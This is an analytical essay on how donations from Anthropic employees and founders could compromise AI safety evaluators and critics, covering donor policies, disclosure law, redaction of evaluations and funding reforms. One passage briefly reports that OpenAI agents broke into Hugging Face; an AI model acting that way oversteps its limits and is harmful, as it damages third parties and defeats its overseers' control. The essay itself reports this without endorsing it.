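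FAR.AI also has a rule that protects criticism directly, and such a rule works even when nobody knows who the donors are. FAR.AI may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but it promises never to accept terms that restrict its comments on publicly available ones. It will withhold findings to prevent clear safety harms, but not to protect a company from competition.

In March, neither the Center for AI Safety nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees, and it isn't clear whether either has adopted one since. The lack of a policy matters more for the Center for AI Safety, because Anthropic's staff are more likely to fund it. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors, plus a $1.6 million match from the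 Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nearly half of the total therefore came through a fund that depends mainly on Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and a rule about employees wouldn't have affected that money.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism takes no money from companies that develop the most advanced AI and, at least as of March, no personal donations from their employees. In September, it also returned $28,650 raised through Manifund and stopped accepting money through the platform, because it objected to Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had run Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud. The refund was unrelated to Anthropic, but it shows that a nonprofit can refuse money because of the organisation that passes it on, even if it has no objection to the donors.

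| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees | Known changes since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free model access | Refuses them | Written ban now covers all employees of frontier AI companies |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses it from frontier developers | Refuses them | No longer accepts money through Manifund |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment for work | No stated limit | None to its rules, but a much larger grant from Coefficient |
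| FAR.AI | Accepts up to 10% of its revenue | No published policy in March | None |
| Center for AI Safety | Unclear | No published policy in March | Unclear |
| MIRI | Unclear | No published policy in March | Unclear |

None of these groups appears to have changed its rules because of the listing. Most of Anthropic's staff cannot donate their stock until spring, so the groups without a rule have until then to write one. After that, a group may have to set its policy while deciding whether to accept a particular donation.

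### What Anthropic requires of its reviewers

The revised RSP requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. This plainly excludes a reviewer that owns Anthropic shares, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a nonprofit that owns none and pays its staff with donations from Anthropic's engineers. Karnofsky deserves credit for warning about his colleagues becoming major donors to potential reviewers before most of them could give much, but his remark didn't settle whether their gifts would count as a financial interest.

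Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to governance and review among the latest amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) took a broader view of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a better test, because a group can depend on a company without owning any of it.

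It still leaves open whether employees' donations count as the company's. Suppose 100 early employees each give $60,000 from their donor-advised funds to an evaluator with a budget of $10 million. The evaluator has received nothing directly from Anthropic, yet it would lose 60% of its budget if those donors left. If the employees had filled their funds using the three-for-one match, $4.5 million of the $6 million would have come from stock that Anthropic gave. For a reader's purposes, that evaluator is financially dependent on Anthropic, however the donations are recorded.

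Anthropic openly pays one of its evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who work inside Anthropic. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

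Anthropic works with METR, an evaluator that would refuse a $500 donation from a junior Anthropic engineer, and with Accenture, an evaluator that it pays directly. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, could depend on Anthropic more heavily. Readers of an Accenture evaluation will at least know that Anthropic paid for it. If hundreds of Anthropic employees gave an evaluator the same total through donor-advised funds, its readers might never find out.

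### Coefficient Giving and the Moskovitz-Tuna stake

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. The list includes family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors. Coefficient's lawyers decide how to handle each conflict. They may ask the employee to disclose the conflict to whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the employee from the decision. Staff also can't trade shares of companies on a restricted list.

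These rules would apply to a grant officer who is considering a grant to one of Anthropic's critics and whose partner works at the company. But they cover employees' private interests, and the public summary of the policy doesn't mention Anthropic or the investments of Coefficient's donors. A grant officer must disclose a $60 bottle of wine from a grantee, but the summary doesn't require disclosure of the stake in Anthropic that belonged to Coefficient's main funders, which may be worth billions.

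The public has learned about Coefficient's ties to Anthropic piecemeal. Karnofsky posted about his wife's equity, for example, and Carlsmith posted about his new job. Pollard reports that a spokesperson revealed to the *New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake to an unnamed nonprofit.

The transfer solves only part of the problem. Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the gains on themselves, so a friendly report on Anthropic won't make them richer through that stock. But if the nonprofit later funds grants they care about, a higher share price will still give them more to donate. They would then be in much the same position as an Anthropic employee whose pledged shares are in a donor-advised fund.

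What must be disclosed depends on the type of nonprofit. A private foundation would have to list its donors, investments and grants in a public tax return. If it uses the calendar year and took the full extension, its return for 2025 was due in November 2026, so the stake could soon become public. Most other kinds of nonprofit could keep the couple's names out of the public version of their returns.

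The secrecy also makes it harder for grantees to be open about their funding. An evaluator with a grant from Coefficient can say so on its website. But it can't tell readers whether its next grant depends on Anthropic's share price unless it knows which nonprofit holds the stock and what the stock will pay for.

### How Transformer handled its own conflict

Journalists who cover this money can also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, and Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* commits it to disclosing funding relationships whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works there. Funders have no say in which stories Transformer writes and don't review them.

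Transformer's March article on Anthropic's donors disclosed, in brackets, support from the grantmaker Coefficient. It also disclosed that Jeff Kaufman, whose argument about giving early it described, had donated to Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center. An update on 12 March added that Longview had donated to Tarbell too. A footnote gave Tarbell's own rule on donations.

The article's disclosures were unusually thorough and gave readers who distrust EA money plenty of information. But the article named Moskovitz as Coefficient's biggest funder without mentioning that he had been an early investor in Anthropic. Transformer probably wasn't hiding this, since his investment was already well known. Its disclosures covered people and groups that had given money to Transformer or Tarbell, but not the investments of those groups' funders.

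The financial links to Anthropic can be less direct at other publications. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that Tarbell, with support from Coefficient and other nonprofits, has placed fellows at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. A reader of a fellow's article about Anthropic would need to know that Tarbell backed the writer, that Coefficient backs Tarbell, and that Coefficient's main funder once invested in Anthropic. Few readers will look up three organisations before deciding how far to trust the article, though these links don't make it wrong.

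### What US charities must publish about donors

US law requires much less disclosure than Epoch or Transformer provides. Most charities that raise money from the public must file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service and show it to anyone who asks. The return lists the charity's total donations, its top salaries and the US organisations to which it granted more than $5,000.

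Charities report large donors to the IRS on a separate form called Schedule B. A charity generally has to list anyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year, but one with broad public support can leave out donors who gave no more than 2% of its total donations. If such a charity raised $20 million, it would only have to list people who gave more than $400,000. Public charities can remove donors' names and addresses from the copy they show the public, but private foundations can't.

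A founder of Anthropic could give $1 million to an evaluator that is a public charity, and the evaluator would have no legal duty to tell its readers about the gift. Some founders must report gifts of stock, but the reports need not name the charity that received them.

The sponsor of a donor-advised fund also files a Form 990, which reports how many accounts it has, how much they hold and which organisations received grants, but doesn't have to show which account a grant came from. Disclosure can also be slow. A charity that uses the calendar year can file its 2027 return as late as November 2028, about a year and a half after most Anthropic employees become free to donate. By then, readers may have relied on several of the charity's reports without knowing who paid for them.

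### Following one gift to an evaluator

Suppose the early employee who pledged $5 million of stock, and now has $20 million in a donor-advised fund thanks to Anthropic's match, recommends a $1 million grant to a pooled AI safety fund in June 2027. The pooled fund then holds $50 million, and a few months later its manager grants $2 million to METR. These amounts are hypothetical, but METR does get money from pooled funds, including Longview's.

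The employee supplied 2% of the pool, so about $40,000 of METR's grant can be traced to them. $30,000 of that began as Anthropic shares.

| Step | Who knows the employee's name | What the public can see | Rules that could stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee and Anthropic put shares into the donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity and Anthropic | The sponsor's total donations | None of the evaluators' rules apply yet |
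| Sponsor sends $1 million to the pooled fund | The sponsor, and the pooled fund unless the employee chose to be anonymous | A grant from the sponsor to the pooled fund | The pooled fund's own policy |
| Pooled fund sends $2 million to METR | METR learns it only if the pooled fund knows and passes it on | That METR has support from the pooled fund | METR's ban probably doesn't apply, because the fund's manager chose METR |
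| METR publishes a report on Anthropic | No one new | METR's list of funders and any conflicts it discloses | METR's conflict-of-interest policy, if METR knows about the money |

Anthropic has to know about the original gift to match it, but it doesn't need to know where the employee's later grants go. A fund that refuses money from AI companies' employees, such as the Astralis Foundation, would turn down such a grant if it knew who was behind it. Other pooled funds decide for themselves whether to accept one.

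METR's ban would work better if the employee recommended a grant directly to METR rather than to the pooled fund. The employee would only be recommending the grant, but METR presumably included the phrase "at the direction of" to cover such cases. If the employee asked the sponsor for anonymity, METR would have to find out who recommended the grant, refuse it, or trust that the donor had read the rule.

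METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through every.org, which combines people's gifts and passes them on in batches. On the same page, METR repeats its ban. If METR doesn't check each name in a batch, it depends on donors to respect the ban.

METR's ban on employees' donations, as written, would still allow some Anthropic-derived money to reach it directly. The ban doesn't cover former employees, even someone who resigned the day before and has $20 million in a donor-advised fund and a lot of Anthropic stock. It also doesn't cover early investors, who were never employees. METR might well refuse gifts from either group under its other rules on conflicts.

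METR uses a sensible test for conflicts among staff who assess risks. It writes down each conflict in full and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the same test should apply to an evaluator's funding, and doubts that putting a charity between a company's money and the evaluator removes the influence. In an example where METR receives $2 million from a $50 million pooled fund, a reasonable outsider would probably not care much if $40,000 of the grant came from Anthropic employees. But if employees had supplied $40 million of the pool, their share of the grant would be $1.6 million, and the outsider might care a lot. The fund's manager might be the only person who could work out that share.

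A pooled fund can also protect the evaluator. If METR doesn't know which Anthropic employees contributed, it can't try to please them, and no single employee can cut off its grant after a critical report. Publishing every donor's name would help readers but would also let the evaluator see whom it might offend. The fund's manager usually knows the names, however, so keeping them secret doesn't remove the pressure on the manager.

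### What disclosure does not cure

Donor lists record money that nonprofits have received, and most of the money at issue here hasn't reached them yet. A nonprofit that hopes for $5 million from Anthropic's staff next summer can truthfully report today that it has received nothing from them. A published policy of refusing such donations does more than a donor list, because it leaves managers with fewer gifts to hope for. METR's staff have no reason to soften a report to win a donation from an Anthropic engineer, since METR would have to turn it down, but they could still hope for money through a pooled fund.

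Disclosure also depends on which questions people have to answer. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes a checklist question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment before the listing, and the answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

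He also criticises the standard for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This gap matters most for donations because an evaluator could complete the checklist honestly while getting much of its budget from people with Anthropic stock.

Even full disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but wouldn't stop a company partly owned by Anthropic from assessing Anthropic's main rival. Readers would have no good way to decide how much to discount Goodfire's findings, so some would ignore the stake and others would dismiss everything Goodfire wrote.

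Rules about donations can't do much about personal ties either. METR refuses company money, but it was still criticized after it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well placed to test their models. That is true, but outsiders still can't tell whether an evaluator's judgment reflects expertise or loyalty.

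A company can also influence what an evaluator publishes without giving it any money. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed this and reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

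Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily in the next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was a gain in openness, and METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take those conclusions largely on trust because they couldn't see most of the best evidence for them.

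Disclosure also doesn't change which groups get money in the first place. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the documents that companies publish about their models. The companies had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small set of foundations, companies and governments funded the outside evaluators, and the funding was much more concentrated than chance would explain. The study could count only the ties that evaluators and funders had disclosed. Full disclosure would give researchers a more complete record of the field's funding, but groups that no donor wanted to fund would still be missing from it.

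## Proposals to protect the independence of critics

Several proposals go further than disclosure and would change how donations reach the groups that judge Anthropic. A nonprofit's board can adopt some on its own, but others require donors to give up control over their gifts, which is harder to arrange.

### Refusing, capping or taking the money at once

METR and the Tarbell Center already refuse donations from AI companies' employees. Refusing is an effective way to discourage organizations from censoring themselves to please potential donors, but they lose whatever the employees would have given.

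Financially independent evaluators can still depend on AI companies for access to their models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about AI safety funding, argues that this is true of the evaluator METR, which can test unreleased models only when the companies let it.

Refusing donations can also make donor selection worse. If the most careful evaluators turn the money down, less careful ones who accept it can hire more people and publish more reports. Other donors would have to make up the difference.

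A cap on money from AI developers, like the one FAR.AI sets, reduces how much funding a group could lose by publishing a harsh report, but the group could still lose some.

Donors could also give an evaluator several years' funding in one payment, with no renewal decision during that period. The evaluator could then criticise Anthropic without losing that money. The idea has precedents in air pollution research and the campaign against smoking.

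Suppose an evaluator spends $5 million a year, all from donors with no connection to Anthropic, and Anthropic employees offer it another $3 million a year for five years. If it capped the employees' donations at 20% of its total budget, it could accept $1.25 million a year, for a total budget of $6.25 million. If the employees gave everything at once, it would receive $15 million and could spend $3 million of that each year. The table shows what happens if the evaluator publishes a damning report at the end of the second year and all the Anthropic donors leave.

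| Policy | Yearly budget at first | Share from Anthropic staff | Five-year spending if donors stay | Five-year spending if they leave | Cost of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $3 million a year | $8 million | 37.5% | $40 million | $31 million | $9 million |
| Refuse | $5 million | none | $25 million | $25 million | nothing |
| 20% cap | $6.25 million | 20% | $31.25 million | $27.5 million | $3.75 million |
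| Five-year gift at once | $8 million | 37.5% | $40 million | $40 million | nothing |

The single gift looks best here only because the table stops after five years. In year four, the managers of an $8 million organisation would know that $3 million a year was about to run out, and would probably start hoping for a second gift. They could announce in advance that they won't take one. They could also invest the $15 million and spend 5% of it, about $750,000, each year more or less indefinitely.

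The evaluator might also try harder to impress the donors before the gift arrived, since they would scrutinise any group to which they were about to give $15 million. Afterwards, the donors couldn't withdraw the money if the evaluator's work became careless. If the gift came as Anthropic shares, the evaluator would need to sell them quickly, or its own criticism could reduce the value of its reserves.

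Another weakness of the cap is that it shrinks when other donors leave, which is when the evaluator most needs money. If an outside donor who gave $2 million a year dropped out, the evaluator could accept only $750,000 from Anthropic's staff instead of $1.25 million, so it would lose $2.5 million in total.

A board could combine the two ideas by applying the 20% cap to the five-year total. The evaluator could then accept $6.25 million at the start, which is the same $1.25 million a year that the annual cap allows but leaves the donors nothing to withdraw. For an evaluator that can't raise enough money elsewhere, this seems better than an annual cap.

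### Sending fundraisers to funds

Some proposals concern how charities ask for the money. ElliotTep (2026) worried in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* that every charity would pitch Anthropic's staff directly. He is the adviser who found that most of the staff he spoke to would rather defer to funds. Contacting an employee makes sense for any one charity, but if hundreds do it, each needs several fundraisers to keep up, and donors who already work very long hours have to turn most charities down. Some employees had found direct pitches stressful.

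ElliotTep also worried about dishonest fundraising. People may misrepresent a project to suit the donor's values, and they sometimes ask a rich person for advice when they really want money. He thought this would backfire over several years of giving, because a donor who feels deceived may give less the next year, or nothing. It also makes donors suspicious of people who are honest with them.

He recommended that charities apply to a suitable fund instead of approaching Anthropic's staff. He said anyone who asks for money should say so plainly, make it easy to refuse, and describe the project's limits as well as its goals. He also encouraged people to build real friendships with donors without planning each conversation around a grant. One commenter who runs global health projects found it hard to follow this advice while being direct, because asking for money early can spoil a friendship.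 The commenter added that he sometimes couldn't tell whether he had an agenda.

The advice to be honest with donors would help a little with self-censorship, because a group that tells donors what it intends to publish has less reason to hide its criticism later. Sending applicants to funds is less likely to help, because it makes critics depend on fund managers, who may guess that their donors would dislike a harsh report.

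ElliotTep, who advised charities to stop pitching, disclosed that his employer, Senterra Funders, recommends funds to Anthropic donors. A commenter called this a significant conflict of interest, because the advice could increase the influence of the funds he promotes. ElliotTep agreed that the advice conveniently suited his job, but said he believed it and that it reflected what Anthropic's staff had told him.

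Abraham Rowe made the strongest objection, arguing that the existing funds were too few and too similar, and that the AI funds seemed to coordinate closely. If nearly all the money went through them, a few dozen people would control it. Rowe expected this to reduce grift, but also experimentation and disagreement with the consensus. He thought the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which let many individuals choose grants, had been an improvement. Someone who had almost received one of those grants also wanted more such experiments but guessed that they wasted a lot of money.

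Other commenters suggested funding circles, in which donors share information but each decides what to fund. A critic could then find one sympathetic donor without approaching Anthropic employees one by one, though donors who are colleagues might still have the same blind spots. Another commenter defended funds because they can sometimes pay charities while donors' shares are still locked up.

In July, Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, reported in *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* (2026) that employees at leading AI companies were still each getting up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. He told charities to become "legibly excellent" by earning high ratings from evaluators the staff already trusted, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. Siobhan Ball, who had raised money through cold emails herself, objected that charities would have to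 prove themselves to the existing gatekeepers and hope to be let through. Lewars's advice offers very little to a group like PauseAI US, which Coefficient has already turned down.

### More grantmakers, with less at stake

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars argued that donors should build up several large, independent grantmakers instead of adding to the biggest one. He considered funding too concentrated when no other funder could step in if a group's main funder withdrew, and he thought this was true of many of Coefficient's grantees. He had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" They may have been asking about ordinary plans, but an organisation with four possible funders would have less reason to ask this before publishing a report.

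This proposal would mainly limit the damage from an overcautious fund manager. Lewars acknowledged that it would be messy and expensive. New grantmakers might poach experienced staff from existing ones, make worse grants at first, and sometimes pay for the same project twice. They might also hire people who all think alike.

The objection Lewars took most seriously is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs only one optimistic backer, even if all the others refuse. He replied that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, who could share information, and that a single dominant funder can make harmful grants too. The curse also partly benefits critics of Anthropic, because a group that most funders dislike needs only one backer.

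One of Lewars's suggestions is a separate foundation for each Anthropic co-founder. The seven foundations might well disagree about malaria or animal welfare, but their founders would all still own Anthropic stock. The proposal would therefore add decision-makers, but each would still have something to lose from a damning report. Lewars runs a donor advisory business and a fund, and he told readers to discount his argument accordingly.

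Under a stricter version, people with no stake in AI companies would choose the grants. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a grantmaker's appeal to donors, argues that AI companies have reason to prefer safety work that also benefits them financially, so others should fund researchers at universities and nonprofits. Anthropic employees could apply this principle by giving to regranters who own no AI stock and have no relatives or job prospects at AI companies.

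Jaan Tallinn already has other people choose his grants because of his investments in AI companies, according to an EA Forum commenter who suspected that those people were more sympathetic to the industry than they realised. A rule about stock can't remove that sympathy, and it would exclude many of the people who know the field best. A donor who disliked a regranter's choices could also pick a different regranter the next year, unless the donor gave the money irrevocably and the regranter served a fixed term.

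### Hidden donors and a fund for critics

Anthropic has said it would prefer evaluators to receive pooled or government funding rather than payment from the company. The manager of an ordinary pool usually knows the donors' names, so a stronger design would hide donors and recipients from each other. An independent administrator would collect the money, and a separate committee would choose the grants without seeing the donors' names. This would prevent evaluators from flattering a particular donor and the committee from protecting one.

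The public couldn't see the donors' names either, but the administrator could solve most of this problem by publishing totals, such as the share of the pool that came from Anthropic employees. Readers would learn how much an evaluator depended on Anthropic without the evaluator learning which donors it might offend. Donors would have to give up thanks, influence and progress reports, and some would probably not give.

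Donors' identities would also be hard to keep secret in such a small field. A donor could tell a friend at an evaluator about a gift, and the people running a pool funded almost entirely by Anthropic staff could guess what the donors wanted without knowing their names. Anonymity works better when donors disagree with one another.

None of these proposals helps a critic whom every committee rejects. In an EA Forum discussion before the listing, one commenter feared that people who considered Anthropic as reckless as its rivals would be "squeezed out" as the new money went to technical research. The original poster agreed that advocacy would probably be neglected and urged individual donors to move money from research to lobbying groups.

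Donors could go further and set aside a fund for critics. The middle estimate is that Anthropic donors will give AI safety groups $1.1 billion in 2028. One percent of that would be $11 million, or 25 times PauseAI US's projected yearly budget. A fund of that size could noticeably reduce donor selection and would hardly affect the money available for research.

A fund for critics would have difficulty deciding who counts as one. If grants depend on criticising Anthropic, a group that comes to think the company is doing well will have a reason to hide that view. Outsiders could also dismiss the fund's grantees as people paid to complain. It would be better to fund a task, such as checking every safety promise Anthropic makes, and to commit to paying the same amount whatever the findings. This arrangement doesn't suit campaigners well, since they have already decided what they want.

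### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has long studied companies that help pay for it. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) traces the institute to a bad relationship between American regulators and vehicle makers. A 1977 law required the companies to test how their emissions affected health, and each side produced science to defend itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies' chief executives decided to set up the institute together, and it opened in 1980.

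The EPA provides half of the institute's core funding, and 28 makers or sellers of vehicles and engines provide the other half. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the board. The board then appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and that committee chooses studies by competition. A different committee reviews the results. The institute publishes all findings and the reviewers' comments, including findings that no sponsor wanted.

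The sponsors have a say in the priorities the institute sets out in its five-year plan, so they can influence which questions it studies, much as donors can in AI safety. They renew their funding every five years and could eventually withdraw it. But they don't choose the scientists or get a private chance to suppress a result.

The most useful feature for AI evaluators is that the two main sponsors want different things. Skewing a result to please the vehicle makers could anger the EPA, which pays just as much. Several hundred Anthropic employees can't provide that balance. Rival AI companies could provide some of it, because OpenAI would have little objection to a report critical of Anthropic, but they would probably all dislike a report calling for the whole industry to slow down. A government or a foundation with no AI investments would provide a better balance.

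Greenbaum was president of the Health Effects Institute, so his account is naturally favourable. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an outside review by the GAO, which is a watchdog for the US Congress, examined the institute's structure, the credibility of its research and whether it had reduced disputes. The EPA, industry and Congress later all called for a reanalysis of two influential air pollution studies, and Greenbaum says the institute's reanalysis was independent and had access to all the data. Both sides' willingness to trust it with this work is better evidence of its independence than its age. The institute is still active, and by its own count produced 17 major reports in 2025.

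The design has spread to the oil and gas industry, where a related programme also keeps sponsors out of the selection and review of research. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton among the programme's funders, alongside the EPA and a private foundation.

The institute also never takes positions on policy. Its board worried that if it did, people would read its later results as support for its earlier positions. A campaign for stricter laws couldn't adopt a similar rule, but an evaluator like METR probably could, though it might have to stop recommending how companies should manage risks.

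### The Truth Initiative

The Truth Initiative is an example of an industry paying for a campaign against itself. In 1998, the largest US tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states and agreed to fund a foundation, then called the American Legacy Foundation, that would discourage young people from smoking. According to a 2006 Delaware Supreme Court ruling, the companies had to pay $25 million a year for nine years, plus $250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years for public education. The total was almost $1.7 billion, and the companies had no right to reduce it in response to an unflattering advertisement.

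The foundation used this freedom in its "truth" campaign. In one television advertisement, young people stood outside a tobacco company with a giant shredder and offered to destroy its embarrassing documents. In a radio advertisement, a dog walker telephoned Lorillard, the country's oldest tobacco company, and offered to sell it dog urine because cigarettes contain urea. The foundation chose this style because research suggested it worked on rebellious teenagers. SHOOT, an advertising trade magazine, described a study that linked the campaign to about 300,000 fewer young smokers in 2002.

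But the settlement also barred using the money for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company, and it defined neither term. California Healthline's *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads* reported that Lorillard threatened to sue in early 2002. The foundation went to court first and argued that Lorillard couldn't sue it because the foundation had never signed the settlement. California Healthline also reported that Lorillard filed its own suit days later.

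A lower court decided in 2005 that vilification meant something stronger than disparagement, and the Supreme Court agreed the following year that the foundation's advertisements were not vilification. But both courts also held that the states had bound the foundation to the settlement when they created it, so Lorillard and the other tobacco companies could sue it over what it said.

By then the dispute had lasted more than four years. The foundation said in a statement quoted by Adweek that the case had threatened to shut it down. Chief Marketer's *'Truth' Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reported that the lawsuit and funding cuts had hampered the campaign, and that the companies' required payments had ended in 2003. The foundation was still looking for money to replace those payments when it won.

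The fixed payments protected the campaign well while they lasted, but one vague sentence in the agreement gave a sponsor another way to pressure it. A gift agreement between Anthropic donors and a critic should therefore contain no ban on disparagement and give the donors no right to sue over what the critic publishes. This precaution is reasonable because Anthropic has in the past used secret non-disparagement terms with departing staff. The critic would also need to start replacing the money years before it ran out.

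The tobacco companies paid because the states had sued them. Nobody can force Anthropic's employees to make scheduled payments to a campaign against their employer, but employees who want to fund one can commit themselves by making the gift irrevocable and letting someone else decide how to spend it.

### Government and outside foundations

The "Moloch" essay expresses hope for more funding from governments and from foundations outside EA. This would reduce self-censorship, because groups would have other places to seek money. It would also reduce donor selection if the new funders had different preferences.

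In the middle estimate for 2028, Anthropic donors give $270 million to groups that judge AI companies. A government that wanted to match this, as the EPA matches vehicle makers' funding of the Health Effects Institute, would have to spend that much every year. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million, or about $5 million a year, so the AI equivalent would cost about 54 times as much. A government could get much of the benefit for less by paying half the budget of a few important evaluators.

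Government funders can also put pressure on the researchers they fund. CleanTechnica's *How EPA Cuts Will Affect US Lives for Generations to Come* (2026) reports that the EPA laid off, reassigned or pressured into retirement more than 1,500 experts in its research office, leaving 124 researchers. An internal memo in one office required future research to "align with agency and administration priorities." An evaluator that relied on the US government could face the same demand, so grants from several governments would be safer than a large grant from one.

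The outside foundations that have begun to fund the field have less connection to Anthropic. Now that the company is listed, their endowments may own a little of its stock through index funds, but probably too little to matter. These foundations would need time to learn a technical field, and they could lose interest. Even so, an evaluator that got a third of its budget from them would be much freer to annoy both Anthropic's staff and Coefficient.

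### Promises that donors and charities can make now

Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, published a simpler set of suggestions in February 2026. Transformer reported that he expected more press attention if Anthropic money reached EA causes, and urged organisations to start investing in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrived. He recommended spending more on legal compliance, conflict-of-interest policies and checks for past harassment or other misconduct by job applicants.

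These measures are easy to adopt, but a conflict-of-interest policy blocks influence only if it specifies which gifts the organisation will refuse or who must step aside. Anschell also found it helpful to ask how an action would look in the *New York Times*. That is a good test for a lavish party, but it could be a bad one for a harsh report on Anthropic, since a nervous manager might decide that it is safest to avoid press coverage altogether.

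An EA Forum user proposed asking or pressuring Anthropic's founders to make their 80% pledges legally binding, and pointed to the poor record of the Giving Pledge. By one count, only eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away at least half of their wealth during their lives or through their estates, though some of the others' estates were still being settled. A commenter liked the idea in general but thought that some people's plans and finances were too complicated for a contract.

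A binding pledge would make the money more certain, but it wouldn't by itself protect critics, because the founders could still choose who got it. It could also increase the pressure on critics. In the earlier example, criticism cut a 30% chance of a $10 million gift by a third, an expected loss of $1 million. If a binding pledge doubled the chance to 60%, and criticism still cut it by a third, the expected loss would be $2 million.

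A contract committing a founder to donate would have to specify who chooses the recipients as well as how much the founder gives. A founder could agree now to transfer a fixed number of shares to a fund when the lock-up ends, with no power to appoint or dismiss the fund's managers. Critics would then have no reason to court the founder for that money, though they would still have to persuade the managers.
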